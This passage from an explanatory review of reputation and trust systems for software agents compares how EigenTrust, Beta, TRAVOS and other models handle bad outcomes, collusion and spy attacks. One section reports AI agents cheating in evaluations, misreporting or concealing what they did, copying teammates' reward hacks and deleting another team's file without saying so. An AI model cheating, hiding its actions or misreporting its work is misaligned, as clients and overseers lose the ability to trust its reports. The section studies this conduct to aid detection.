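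If the record leaves out the large failure, the buyer stays on the second row. The buyer then estimates a 14% chance that the agent is dishonest and an 83% chance that the next large job will go well. With the full record, the chance of the next large job going well would be only 31%.

A positive-only record can do more harm over a longer history. Suppose the dishonest agent takes ten large jobs, cheats on nine and delivers one. The record gains one large success, which multiplies the odds of honesty by 9.5. A buyer who doesn't know about the other nine jobs would put the chance of dishonesty below 2%, so the agent's record would look better than before it started cheating. If the buyer saw all ten outcomes, they would be practically certain that the agent was dishonest.

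The 75% figure is based on the assumption that honest, capable agents do as well on large jobs as on small ones. If large jobs are harder and these agents fail 20% of them, one failure multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only 4.5, which raises the probability of dishonesty to 43%.

The example also leaves out honest agents that are good at small jobs but lack the skill for large ones. If they also succeed on 10% of large jobs, outcomes alone can't distinguish them from the cheats. The difference doesn't matter to a buyer hiring for a large job, who should avoid both, but it does matter to a buyer deciding whether to believe an agent's reports on others. Other evidence might help, such as whether the agent admitted the failure and whether it kept the money.

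### Separate scores for service and for reports

An agent that always serves its clients well and lies only about other agents would pass every test in the example. Some systems, including EigenTrust, make these lies more effective by using one score to judge both an agent's service and its ratings of others. In the earlier example of four agents, Q earned trust by supplying good files, and that trust gave weight to its praise for S. The EigenTrust simulations include peers of this kind, called malicious spies.

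*Decoupling Service and Feedback Trust in a Peer-to-Peer Reputation System* (Swamynathan, Zhao and Almeroth, 2005) gives each peer two ratings. The service rating runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0. The feedback rating runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 1, so a newcomer's reports count in full until they turn out to be wrong.

After A downloads a file from B, it rates the download $r$ as +1 or −1, and B's service rating changes to

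$$s_B \leftarrow \alpha\, s_B + \beta\, r f_A$$

where $f_A$ is A's feedback rating, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how fast old ratings fade. A then checks everyone who rated B earlier. It gives a mark $m$ of 1 to each witness whose rating agreed with its own experience and 0 to the others. The feedback rating of a witness $u$ with $n$ such marks is

$$f_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i f_i$$

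where $f_i$ is the feedback rating of the agent that gave the mark.

This formula is flawed because it divides by the number of marks rather than by their total weight. A 0 from a known liar therefore lowers a witness's rating as much as a 0 from a reliable agent. Suppose nine fully trusted agents confirm a witness's reports and a liar with a feedback rating of 0.1 contradicts one. The witness's rating falls to 0.90, but dividing by the total weight would give 0.99.

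Swamynathan and colleagues simulated 500 peers and 50,000 downloads to compare the two ratings with a conventional system that weights reports by the reporter's service rating. When every peer was either honest in both roles or dishonest in both, the two systems performed about equally well, as one would expect when good service is a reliable sign of honest reporting.

They then added "strategic" peers to a network in which 40% of peers were malicious in both roles. Half of the strategic peers served well and reported falsely, and the other half served badly and reported honestly. The separate ratings now led to far fewer bad downloads and fewer false reports. The simulation deliberately included the mismatch between service and honesty that separate ratings can detect, so it doesn't show how common such agents are. But separate ratings do little harm when the mismatch is absent, so the case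 for keeping them is fairly strong.

#### How a buyer learns which witnesses lie

Yu and Singh already kept separate estimates of an agent's expertise (how well it serves) and its sociability (how well it refers buyers to other good agents). To these they added a weight for each witness. They considered witnesses that invert their true ratings, exaggerate praise or exaggerate criticism. The table shows what each kind would report with exaggeration set at 0.1, as in most of their experiments.

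| Witness | True rating 0.9 | True rating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Inverts | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Exaggerates praise | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Exaggerates criticism | 0.80 | 0.27 |

Each buyer starts by giving every witness a weight of 1. It discounts each testimony by the witness's weight, as Jon did with Alice's and Bob's reports, and combines the results with Dempster's rule. Once it has dealt with the provider and formed its own rating $\rho$, it turns each testimony into a probability $p$ and updates the weight. In the simplest version the rule is

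$$w \leftarrow w\left(1-\frac{|p-\rho|}{2}\right)$$

If a witness reports 0.1 and the buyer's own rating is 0.9, the gap is 0.8 and the witness's weight falls from 1 to 0.6.

Yu and Singh simulated 70 honest agents and 10 of each of the three lying kinds. After 5,000 rounds, the average weight given to witnesses that inverted their ratings had fallen to about 0.2, while honest witnesses kept nearly all of their weight. The average error in predicting a provider's rating started at 0.31 and dropped below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds. Learning which witnesses to believe reduced the error more than asking more witnesses did. At 5,000 rounds, raising the number of witnesses from one to six cut the error only from 20% to 17%.

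These witnesses lied in the same way about everyone, which made them easy to identify. Yu and Singh argue that the method would also work against witnesses that lie only sometimes or only to some agents. That seems plausible for false praise, because a buyer who believes it will hire the provider and discover the truth. But a buyer who believes a false accusation will avoid the provider, and so may never find out it was false.

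Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, identifies two further limits. A buyer with little experience has nothing to check the testimony against, so liars keep their full weight. Weights can also only fall, so a witness that makes an honest mistake can never regain the weight it lost. However, this also stops a liar from regaining credibility by making many accurate reports on trivial matters.

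Zhang's own method deals with inexperienced buyers by adding a public measure of each witness, based on the witness's ratings of all sellers, including those the buyer has never met. PeerTrust, a reputation system for peer-to-peer communities, compares how two peers rated the partners they have in common. Swamynathan and colleagues doubt that peers in a large network would share enough partners for this comparison to work.

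A seller that changes its conduct can also make honest witnesses seem dishonest. Zhang describes this problem in TRAVOS, a 2006 model that judges a witness by how its similar past advice turned out. Suppose a witness bought a small job from the dishonest agent in the example and truthfully praised the work. A buyer then pays for a large job because of this praise and loses its money. Under Yu and Singh's rule, with the report at 1 and the buyer's rating at 0, the honest witness would lose half its weight. Reports need to state the job's size so that the buyer can compare the praise with a job of the same kind.

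### Scores for each dimension or context

Each rating in FIRE covers one aspect, such as quality or honesty, so a buyer can keep a separate score for each. Wang and Vassileva's model for file sharing, which Zhang reviews, estimates a provider's download speed, file quality and file types separately. It assumes that these aspects are independent once the provider's overall trustworthiness is known. Zhang doubts this because a user may care about the quality of videos but hardly at all about the quality of text files.

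Keeping several scores helps only if the buyer combines them sensibly. An average lets skill make up for dishonesty, so an agent with 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for honesty gets the same 0.6 as one with 0.6 for both. A buyer that sets a minimum for each score would reject the first agent if the minimum for honesty were above 0.2.

In *Buyer feedback as a filtering mechanism for reputable sellers*, Laureti, Slanina and colleagues model a market that separates a seller's honesty from how well its product suits the buyer. Honesty $h$ is how much quality the seller gives for the price, and fit $q$ is how close the product comes to what the buyer wanted. The buyer's satisfaction is $h \times q$, so a half-honest seller with exactly the right product and an honest seller with a poor match can both leave a buyer with a satisfaction of 0.5. If buyers reported only their satisfaction, these two sellers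 would look the same. In the model, buyers rate honesty itself, so each seller's reputation settles at its true $h$.

In the simpler version of the model, a buyer considers one product and buys it with probability $h^{\alpha} q$, where $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to reputation. Each sale earns the seller $1-h+m$, with $m$ as the minimum profit margin. For a given fit, a seller's profit is proportional to

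$$h^{\alpha}(1-h+m)$$

which is highest when $h = \alpha(1+m)/(\alpha+1)$. With a minimum margin of 0.1, the most profitable level of honesty is 0.55 when $\alpha$ is 1, 0.83 when it is 3, and full honesty when it is 10. The numerical results of Laureti and colleagues show average honesty rising with $\alpha$ in the same way, and rising further when buyers compare several offers. All this rests on buyers being able to tell a dishonest sale from a bad match, which is the difficult part in practice.

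The distinction between ability and integrity also affects how much evidence from one field should count in another. Some systems for AI agents keep a separate record for each field, which makes sense for ability but not for fraud. A client who catches a coding agent inventing its test results has some reason to distrust its answers to medical questions too. A system that gives every agent a neutral record in each new field would discard that warning, and a dishonest agent could keep cheating by moving between fields under the same name. Recording ability separately for each field and honesty across all fields would avoid this, as long as the record distinguishes fraud from failure.

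### Weighting by the value at stake

Weighting outcomes by price, as the Beta system can, helps expose an agent that cheats only on large jobs. In the example with three types, counting the large failure as ten small ones lowers the Beta score from 0.91 to 0.66, and counting it as 50 lowers it to 0.29. A score of 0.29 is close to the full model's 31% for the next large job, but it would also apply to the next small job, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time.

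*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tests what happens when sellers try to exploit a reputation system. Its simulated market had 1,000 products, most of them cheap, and 100 buyers. There were 250 honest sellers, 250 that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that followed whichever strategy was under test. An honest seller kept 25% of the price, while a seller that cheated shipped nothing and kept all of it. Buyers discovered the fraud after 14 days and always reported truthfully.

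In one strategy, sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping enough honest sales to maintain a decent ratio. In another, sellers cheated every client, then abandoned the account and opened a new one. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's over the second half of a 1,000-day run.

| System | Cheats at random | Cheats on large sales | Keeps returning under new names |
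|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 5,573% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 292% |

Four of the five systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty. The exception was Tran and Cohen's, whose buyers learn only from their own purchases, a handicap in a market where sellers come and go. When sellers chose which buyers to cheat, only Basic Trunits kept honesty more profitable. All five systems take bad outcomes into account, and no buyer lied, so missing or false complaints can't explain why Beta, TRAVOS and Yu and Singh's model failed against these sellers. All three counted a fraud on an expensive item the same as one on a cheap item.

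Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen designed themselves, gives sellers units of trust. Each sale ties up a number of units that depends on its value. The seller gets them back with a bonus if it delivers, and loses them if it cheats. A seller without enough units can't make the sale, so a string of tiny sales won't earn enough units for a large fraud. However, new sellers need some units to start with, and the cheats that kept returning under new names relied on these. A seller may also earn more units than its honest business needs and use the surplus for fraud.

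TRAVOS did much worse than the Beta system against cheating on large sales, although both use the same basic formula. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough experience of a seller, it stops listening to others, so it misses their warnings when the seller starts to cheat. To guard against false reports, TRAVOS also discounts witnesses until they prove reliable. This slowed buyers down without any benefit in a market where every witness was honest.

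Kerr and Cohen did not try to optimise the cheats' settings, so a more careful cheat might do even better. The cheats also did not need to know which system they faced. When each ran several strategies at once through different accounts, their profits ranged from 288% of an honest seller's under the Beta system to 6,765% under Tran and Cohen's. Two-thirds of the sellers in the market were dishonest, so although the results show that these weaknesses exist, they are weaker evidence of how much a cheat would earn where most sellers are honest.

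Weighting outcomes by price limits fraud but doesn't make it unprofitable. Suppose buyers hire any seller whose share of good outcomes, weighted by price, is at least 90%. To cheat on a $1,000 sale and keep a 90% score, a seller needs $9,000 of honest sales. Without the weighting, nine $1 sales would be enough. With Kerr and Cohen's margins, the seller earns $3,250 ($2,250 from the honest sales and $1,000 from the fraud), compared with $2,500 if it had been honest throughout. It still gains from cheating unless the lower score loses it enough business.

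### How much should one bad act count?

In the late 1980s the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found that people learn more about someone's morality from bad acts and more about their ability from good performances. They attributed this to people's expectations. A dishonest person is expected to behave honestly much of the time, but an honest person is expected to steal hardly ever, so a theft reveals more about morality than an honest act does. A strong chess player may lose to a beginner on a bad day, but a beginner almost never beats a master, so a win reveals more about ability than a loss does.

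In Bayesian terms, an act's weight as evidence is the ratio of its probabilities under the two types. The next table lists these ratios for the example and adds a hard problem that capable agents solve 30% of the time and less capable ones 1% of the time.

| Outcome | Ratio | In favour of |
|---|---|---|
| Large job fails | 18 | Dishonest over honest |
| Large job succeeds | 9.5 | Honest over dishonest |
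| Small job fails | 8 | Less capable over capable |
| Small job succeeds | 1.6 | Capable over less capable |
| Hard problem unsolved | 1.4 | Less capable over capable |
| Hard problem solved | 30 | Capable over less capable |

The large jobs and the hard problem follow the psychological pattern, but the small jobs don't. On routine work that capable agents nearly always get right, a failure is stronger evidence about ability than a success is. The asymmetry depends on how often each type of agent behaves a given way, not on fixed weights for morality and ability.

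The finding therefore supports giving heavy weight to acts that honest agents almost never commit, such as forging a report or taking payment and delivering nothing. It doesn't support multiplying every bad outcome by the same factor, because many bad outcomes are accidents. The finding is also about how people judge other people, so a designer who wants the right weights for software agents has to measure how often honest and dishonest agents fail.

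*Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) analyses a "con-man" agent that builds up trust, cheats once, rebuilds its trust and cheats again. Its success shows the danger of ignoring the causes of an agent's behaviour. To keep returning to a Beta score of 0.9, the con-man needs only nine good acts for each bad one, however often it has cheated before. Salehi-Abari and White proved that such an agent can exploit the Beta score, FIRE and an early model by Yu and Singh indefinitely, though it has to know the settings of FIRE and of Yu and Singh's model.

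Their alternative, AER, makes trust harder to regain after each bad act. A good act closes a fraction of the gap to full trust, and each bad act shrinks that fraction and increases the penalty for the next one. With a starting fraction of 0.1, a starting penalty of 0.2 and an adjustment rate of 0.1, the con-man needs 4 good acts to recover from its first fraud, then 8, 15 and 30 for the next three, so it can't keep cheating at a steady rate.

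An honest agent that fails by accident on 5% of its jobs would face the same rising penalty. After its fourth accident, it would need 30 successes in a row, which it has a 21% chance of achieving. AER therefore suits a record of proven frauds much better than a record of failed jobs.

### False accounts of good work

Weighting and separate scores depend on somebody recording a bad outcome. An agent that delivers a good result but lies about how it got there may leave no bad outcome to record. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes hacking tests in which AI models had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system that was off limits. A client who checked only the string would record a successful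 cheat as a good outcome.

Asking models whether they cheated is not reliable, because they did not consistently admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive, since some may have misunderstood the rules. It also found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, which is a good reason not to infer honesty from a capability score.

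Inspecting some of an agent's work can produce evidence of cheating to record. If an agent cheats on 10% of its jobs and inspectors examine 10% of them closely, each job has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance of catching it at least once is 33% over 40 jobs and 87% over 200. The client should record the discovery as evidence about honesty, because the job itself may have gone well.

Cheating rates vary widely even among capable agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, listed the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks in December 2026, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the figures for several other models.

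| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be explained that way.

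A buyer could use such figures as a starting estimate for a new agent that runs on a known model. But an average of 8% could come from an agent that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in two scenarios out of 25 and never in the others. So the buyer would need the rate for jobs similar to their own.

An AI agent's honesty is also not necessarily stable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

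This weakens the three-type example's assumption that an agent is permanently honest or dishonest. If nearly every agent cheats after seeing another cheat successfully, catching one in that situation reveals little about how it differs from the rest. Its conduct when it works alone would be better evidence of what it will do for a client who hires it alone. A record would be more useful if it noted which other agents took part in a job and what they could see of each other's work.

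The experiments also suggest being careful about how much detail a report of bad conduct includes. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Vaid's agents saw the dishonest work itself, but a public reputation record could include only what buyers need to know, which is that an agent cheated and how serious it was, without giving other agents a method to copy.

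## What happened when the two kinds of record were simulated?

Few simulations isolate the effect of reporting bad outcomes by running the same agents through two reputation systems that differ only in how they treat those outcomes. Most compare systems that differ in several ways, so an improvement may have little to do with reports of bad outcomes. The largest gains come from using those reports to identify who vouches for cheats.

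### A file-sharing network with spies

In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2007), Donato, Paniccia and colleagues tried to fix a weakness in EigenTrust, which sets each peer's negative opinions to zero. They used the file-sharing simulator that Kamvar and colleagues had built to test EigenTrust.

The network had 100 good peers, 5 pre-trusted peers and a varying number of malicious ones. Each peer shared files on a few subjects. A peer that wanted a file broadcast a request, chose one of the peers that answered, and tried again if the file was bad. After each cycle of requests, the system recalculated every peer's score. Good peers sent a bad file by accident 2% of the time.

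Each test consisted of six runs of 50 cycles. Donato and colleagues measured the share of downloads that were bad, excluding the first 15 cycles of each run because the scores had not yet settled.

In the simplest attack, each malicious peer served only bad files, praised peers that sent it bad files and criticised peers that sent it good ones. In other attacks, the malicious peers formed a group whose members all praised each other, or served some good files to appear honest.

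EigenTrust performed fairly well against these attacks but badly against malicious spies. A spy always serves good files, so its own clients have no reason to complain, but it gives good ratings only to accomplices that serve bad files. EigenTrust then passes the trust the spy has earned to those accomplices.

### Badness and dishonesty

Donato and colleagues added two scores based on bad reports. A peer's badness is the sum of the bad reports about it, weighted by how much the network trusts each reporter:

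$$\text{badness}_i=\sum_j d_{ji}\,t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the EigenTrust score of peer $j$, and $d_{ji}$ is the share of $j$'s negative opinions that are about $i$. Each peer's shares add up to 1, so a peer doesn't gain influence by complaining more.

Badness can't expose a spy, because spies serve only good files. A peer's dishonesty is therefore the total badness of the peers it has praised:

$$\text{dishonesty}_i=\sum_{k\in P_i}\text{badness}_k$$

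The paper defines $P_i$ as the peers that $i$ has "assessed", but Donato and colleagues' slides limit it to the peers that $i$ has rated positively. The slides' definition makes more sense, because under the paper's definition a victim that reported a cheat would look as dishonest as the cheat's accomplice.

In the earlier EigenTrust example, Q and S praise each other. A, the pre-trusted peer, has a negative overall opinion only of S, which sent it 30 bad files, so all of A's blame falls on S. With $a=0.5$, the scores are as follows.

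| Agent | EigenTrust score | Badness | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.13 | 0 | 0.60 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0 |

S has a badness of 1 × 0.60 = 0.60, and Q has a dishonesty of 0.60 because it praised S. EigenTrust alone ranked S above R, the newcomer. The badness and dishonesty scores would let a buyer reject S for its files and Q for praising S.

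The system needs a cutoff for each score, because honest peers can have some badness too. If R sent A a single file and it happened to be bad, R would have a badness of about 0.02. Donato and colleagues first considered using the average as the cutoff. In the example, the average is 0.12 for both scores, which would catch only S and Q. But when few peers are malicious, the average is low and honest peers with a little bad luck end up above it. In a network with no malicious peers, the rule would still reject anyone who had more accidents than average. Donato and colleagues therefore tuned the cutoffs and got the false positive rate below 3%.

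### How much did the added scores help?

The next table shows the share of downloads that were bad, first under EigenTrust alone and then with badness and dishonesty added. The percentages of malicious peers include the spies.

| Malicious peers | Group that praises itself | Group with spies | Group with spies that also praises good peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% → 3% | 10% → 3% | 6% → 3% |
| 10% | 6% → 3% | 23% → 3% | 6% → 3% |
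| 25% | 7% → 3% | 39% → 3% | 15% → 3% |
| 50% | 10% → 2% | 56% → 2% | 36% → 2% |
| 70% | 15.5% → 2% | 60% → 2% | 50% → 2% |

Spies made EigenTrust perform much worse. When 5% of peers were malicious, or about six in a network of roughly 110, one download in ten was bad. With the added scores, bad downloads fell to about the rate at which good peers make mistakes, so the malicious peers were almost completely shut out. Without spies, the added scores had much less to improve.

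In the last column, the malicious peers also praised good peers to look less suspicious. This passed some of their trust to the good peers, so EigenTrust did a little better than it did against ordinary spies.

#### Malicious peers that rate honestly

Donato and colleagues then tested peers that served bad files but rated others truthfully. The table shows the results with 70% malicious peers.

| Attack | EigenTrust | With added scores |
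|---|---|---|
| Always bad files, false ratings | 14% | 2% |
| Always bad files, honest ratings | 13% | 11% |
| Some good files, false ratings | 25% | 2% |
| Some good files, honest ratings | 11% | 10% |
| Spies and accomplices | 60% | 2% |
| Spy attack combined with honest raters that always serve bad files | 42% | 12% |
| Spy attack combined with honest raters that serve some good files | 18% | 13% |

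The top two rows are the most informative because the malicious peers served the same files in both. Trusted peers should therefore have complained about them equally, and their badness should have been about the same. But the added scores cut bad downloads by 12 percentage points when the malicious peers lied and by only 2 when they told the truth. Most of the 12-point gain must have come from the dishonesty score, though calculating that score also requires the bad reports used to calculate badness.

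Badness probably did so little on its own because of how it is calculated. Each reporter has one unit of blame to divide among all the peers it dislikes, so the badness of the whole network can never add up to more than 1. When 70% of peers are malicious, each of the roughly 245 malicious peers gets a tiny share, which is hard to distinguish from what an honest peer gets for its accidents. Dishonesty avoids this problem because a liar's score adds up the badness of all the bad peers it praises, and there can be dozens of them.

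A supplier of bad files could therefore do better by rating honestly. Buyers still benefit, because honest ratings help everyone else identify peers to avoid. But when 70% of peers were malicious, 11% of downloads were still bad.

### What the test leaves open

EigenTrust is clipped, not positive-only, so the experiment compared a system that uses some of the information in bad outcomes with one that uses more. A positive-only system would probably have done worse than EigenTrust against peers that mix good and bad files, because the bad files would never have offset the good ones in a peer's score. Donato and colleagues did not test such a system, so their figures don't measure how much worse.

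The tuned cutoffs also make the results look better than an operator could expect. The experimenter in a simulation knows which peers are good and can adjust the cutoffs until few of them are harmed. The operator of a real network doesn't know which peers are good, and the right cutoff depends on how many malicious peers there are. Donato and colleagues listed cutoffs that adapt to the attack as future work.

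"Dishonesty" is also a stronger word than the formula justifies. The formula treats praise for a badly rated peer as evidence of lying, so if an agent cheats only strangers, its regular clients would get a high dishonesty score for praising it truthfully.

The most serious gap in the simulations is false accusation. In the simplest attack, malicious peers give good peers bad ratings, but these carry little weight because few peers trust the malicious ones. The spies, whose accusations would count, give only praise. Donato and colleagues left the study of groups that conspire to discredit honest peers to later work.

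The five-agent example suggests that such a group could do a lot of damage. With $a=0.2$, Q has an EigenTrust score of 0.26. Suppose Q gives P one bad rating. Because this is Q's only negative opinion, P receives all of Q's blame, and its badness rises to 0.26. A has praised P, so A's dishonesty also rises to 0.26. If the cutoff is the average, again 0.12 for both scores, the system rejects P, Q, S and even A, the pre-trusted peer. Only R, which has never done anything, passes both tests. A tuned cutoff might prevent this particular result, but the method needs protection against trusted liars before anyone relies on it.

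### Catching spies without bad reports

A system can also catch spies without using bad reports. Donato and colleagues tried methods borrowed from web spam research that use only good ratings.

One method reverses the direction of every good rating and runs EigenTrust again from the pre-trusted peers. Trust then flows from each peer to those that praised it. In the example, A passes trust to P, which praised A, but none reaches Q or S, because they praised only each other. The system can then reject every peer with a reversed score of zero. This method and the others tested all reduced the damage from spies.

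Attackers can easily counter this by praising some good peers. S would need to give A only one good rating to receive some reversed trust. Requiring a minimum reversed score helps if the malicious peers praise fewer than about a fifth of the good ones, but it also penalises honest peers that few others can reach in the reversed network.

Another method ignores trust that arrives over very short chains, because malicious peers get most of their trust from accomplices one or two steps away. It did better than EigenTrust when there were few malicious peers but became unreliable when there were many. Donato and colleagues found that, of the methods they tried, only badness and dishonesty held up against every type of attack.

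In *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, Marcianò looks for pairs of agents that trust each other highly and about equally but that hardly anyone else trusts. In an example with 12 agents, the method flags two colluding pairs but not a group of three honest agents who also trust each other, because the rest of the community trusts those three too. The method is meant to find colluders without lowering honest agents' scores, a side effect that Marcianò attributes to EigenTrust. But a spy would pass this check, because its satisfied clients trust it. Marcianò also chose both the trust values and the thresholds, so the example shows only that the calculation works on one set of numbers.

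### EigenTrust against subjective logic

In *An Evaluation Framework for Reputation Management Systems*, West, Kannan and colleagues compared EigenTrust with a version of TNA-SL. TNA-SL uses subjective logic, so it keeps bad outcomes that EigenTrust would clip. To make the comparison fair, they gave both systems the same full sequence of file requests, written in advance. They measured how often good users received valid files.

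In most tests, 50 users made 50,000 requests. When malicious users served bad files but rated honestly, both TNA-SL and EigenTrust handled them easily. When they also lied in their ratings, TNA-SL still did very well, while EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers did only slightly better than choosing at random. With five pre-trusted peers, both systems stayed close to the best possible result until about two-thirds of the users were malicious.

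TNA-SL's record of bad outcomes is at most part of the reason for its lead. In TNA-SL, each user has its own view of the others and gives more weight to its own experience, whereas EigenTrust gives every user the same set of scores. West and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to this difference, though they also mention TNA-SL's ability to express negative trust. With 50,000 requests, each user had dealt with every other user about 20 times, so its own experience was an excellent guide. When West and colleagues cut the number of requests to 500, most pairs of users had never dealt with each other, and EigenTrust beat TNA-SL in many of the tests.

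TNA-SL is also much slower than EigenTrust. A run with 50 users took about two seconds under EigenTrust and two and a half minutes under TNA-SL. With 100 users, EigenTrust took five seconds and TNA-SL took more than ten minutes. Much of the extra time comes from calculating a separate view for every user rather than from storing bad outcomes.

#### A disagreement about spies

West and colleagues also tested a group much like the spies, in which some members served good files and vouched for others that served bad ones. EigenTrust did badly against this group without pre-trusted peers, but adding them largely solved the problem. Donato and colleagues' simulation also included pre-trusted peers, yet spies still caused up to 60% of downloads to be bad.

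The two simulations may disagree because they choose partners differently. In the one by West and colleagues, good users always download from the highest-scoring user available. In a run with only good users, EigenTrust sent 90% of downloads to 20% of them. An accomplice's undeserved trust has little effect if a few pre-trusted users and their favourites still score higher. Donato and colleagues use scores to set the probability of choosing each peer, so an accomplice with a moderate score is still chosen sometimes. Always choosing the highest scorer looks safer, but it would quickly overload the most trusted agents.

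### Five systems under attack

In *Resistance of Trust Management Systems Against Malicious Collectives*, Novotný and Zavoral (2014) compared five systems in a simulator called P2PTrustSim. They repeated each simulation 20 times, with 200 peers, 80 of them malicious. They had each honest peer use one service every ten minutes for a simulated day, and counted the bad services in the last hour.

The table shows the number of bad services as a fraction of the number under the same attack with no reputation system. A value of 0 means the system stopped the attack, and a value of 1 means it made no difference. The spies in the last row also used services outside their group and rated them honestly to gain credibility as witnesses.

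| Attack | EigenTrust | PeerTrust | H-Trust | WTR | BubbleTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious peers all praise each other | 0 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Spies | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Spies that also rate outsiders honestly | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

With spies in the network, honest peers did slightly worse with EigenTrust than with no system. About 55% of the services they received using EigenTrust were bad, which fits well with the 39% and 56% that Donato and colleagues found when 25% and 50% of peers were malicious. Novotný and Zavoral got this result despite giving EigenTrust an advantage by making 10% of the honest peers pre-trusted. It strengthens the case that the weakness to spies comes from EigenTrust rather than from one particular simulator.

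The success of BubbleTrust is harder to interpret. Novotný and Zavoral designed both BubbleTrust and some of the attacks, and the five systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much reports of bad conduct contributed. PeerTrust averages clients' satisfaction, so a bad outcome lowers a peer's score, but it gave almost no protection against these attacks. Recording bad outcomes is evidently not enough if a system relies on reports from the wrong peers.

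Novotný and Zavoral reached a similar conclusion. They blamed the failures mainly on how the systems rate witnesses, and noted that BubbleTrust checks each witness's reports against the experience of the whole network. The dishonesty score similarly uses other people's experiences to judge the person giving praise.

Checking witnesses also made attacks take more work. With spies, the malicious peers needed about 30 extra transactions for every bad service they passed off under BubbleTrust, compared with about two under EigenTrust (counting each faked transaction as half). Many of the extra transactions were honest services. Under BubbleTrust, the spies in the last row of the table provided nearly 18 useful services for each bad one. Other peers might even have benefited from them overall, depending on how harmful the bad services were, since a single virus could easily do more harm than 18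 good files do good.

### A model with scores for disrepute and conflict

Majd and Balakrishnan (2016), in *A reputation-oriented trust model for multi-agent environments*, give each provider separate scores for reputation, disrepute and conflict. A buyer asks other agents, called advisors, about their good and bad dealings with each provider. Reputation combines how satisfied the advisors were, what share of their dealings went well, how reliable each advisor is, and how many of them knew the provider. Disrepute does the same for the dealings that went badly. Conflict is the smaller of the good and bad shares, so it is highest when half the dealings went well.

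A standard decision method called TOPSIS combines the three scores. It defines an ideal provider and a worst possible one, then picks the provider that is closest to the ideal and furthest from the worst.

Majd and Balakrishnan simulated 10 to 20 agents, including one buyer, over 500 interactions and repeated each setting ten times. Their model had an average accuracy between 0.67 and 0.72, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for three older models. It was the most accurate in all nine settings, but its lead over the next best model averaged only about 0.03.

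The comparison provides little evidence that storing disrepute helps. One of the three older models, FTM, already counts good and bad outcomes, and the new model also changes how the buyer chooses a provider. A fair test would have compared TOPSIS with and without the disrepute score.

The paper also reports reputation values as high as 2.66 and conflict values as high as 0.73, although its formulas limit them to 1 and 0.5. It's unclear what accuracy measures, because the paper describes it both as choosing a trustworthy provider and as choosing the most trustworthy one. If any trustworthy provider counts, a random choice would score 0.75 in the settings where three-quarters of the providers are trustworthy, which is higher than any of the four models scored.

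### Changing only the treatment of bad ratings

*A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of record. Its results include pairs of runs that differ only in whether the system's "Downrating" option is on.

Clients rate each purchase from 0 to 1. The system multiplies each rating by the price, adds up the results for each supplier, and blends this sum with the supplier's previous score. With the Downrating option off, a rating of 0 has the same effect as no rating, so the shared record is positive-only. With it on, a rating of 0 becomes −1 and reduces the sum. The option also lowers middling ratings (0.5 becomes 0.33), but otherwise it isolates the effect of bad ratings quite well.

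The simulated market had 1,000 agents trading for six months, and 20% of them were scammers or accomplices. Suppliers made up 10% of all agents. Honest clients rated scammers 0 and never bought from them again, while accomplices rated them 1. Each bad agent made ten times as many purchases as an honest one, but in the runs compared here its average purchase was a twentieth of the size. Honest clients chose at random among suppliers with a score of at least 0.4.

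Without a reputation system, honest clients lost 1.1% of their spending to scams. The table shows three pairs of runs. The average scores follow from the accuracy figures Kolonin and colleagues report.

| Settings | Downrating | Lost to scams | Average score of honest agents | Average score of bad agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers start at 0.5, old score counts for half | Off | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
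| | On | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Newcomers start at 0.9, old score counts for a tenth | Off | 0.4% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| | On | 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Same, but without stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 | Off | 1.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
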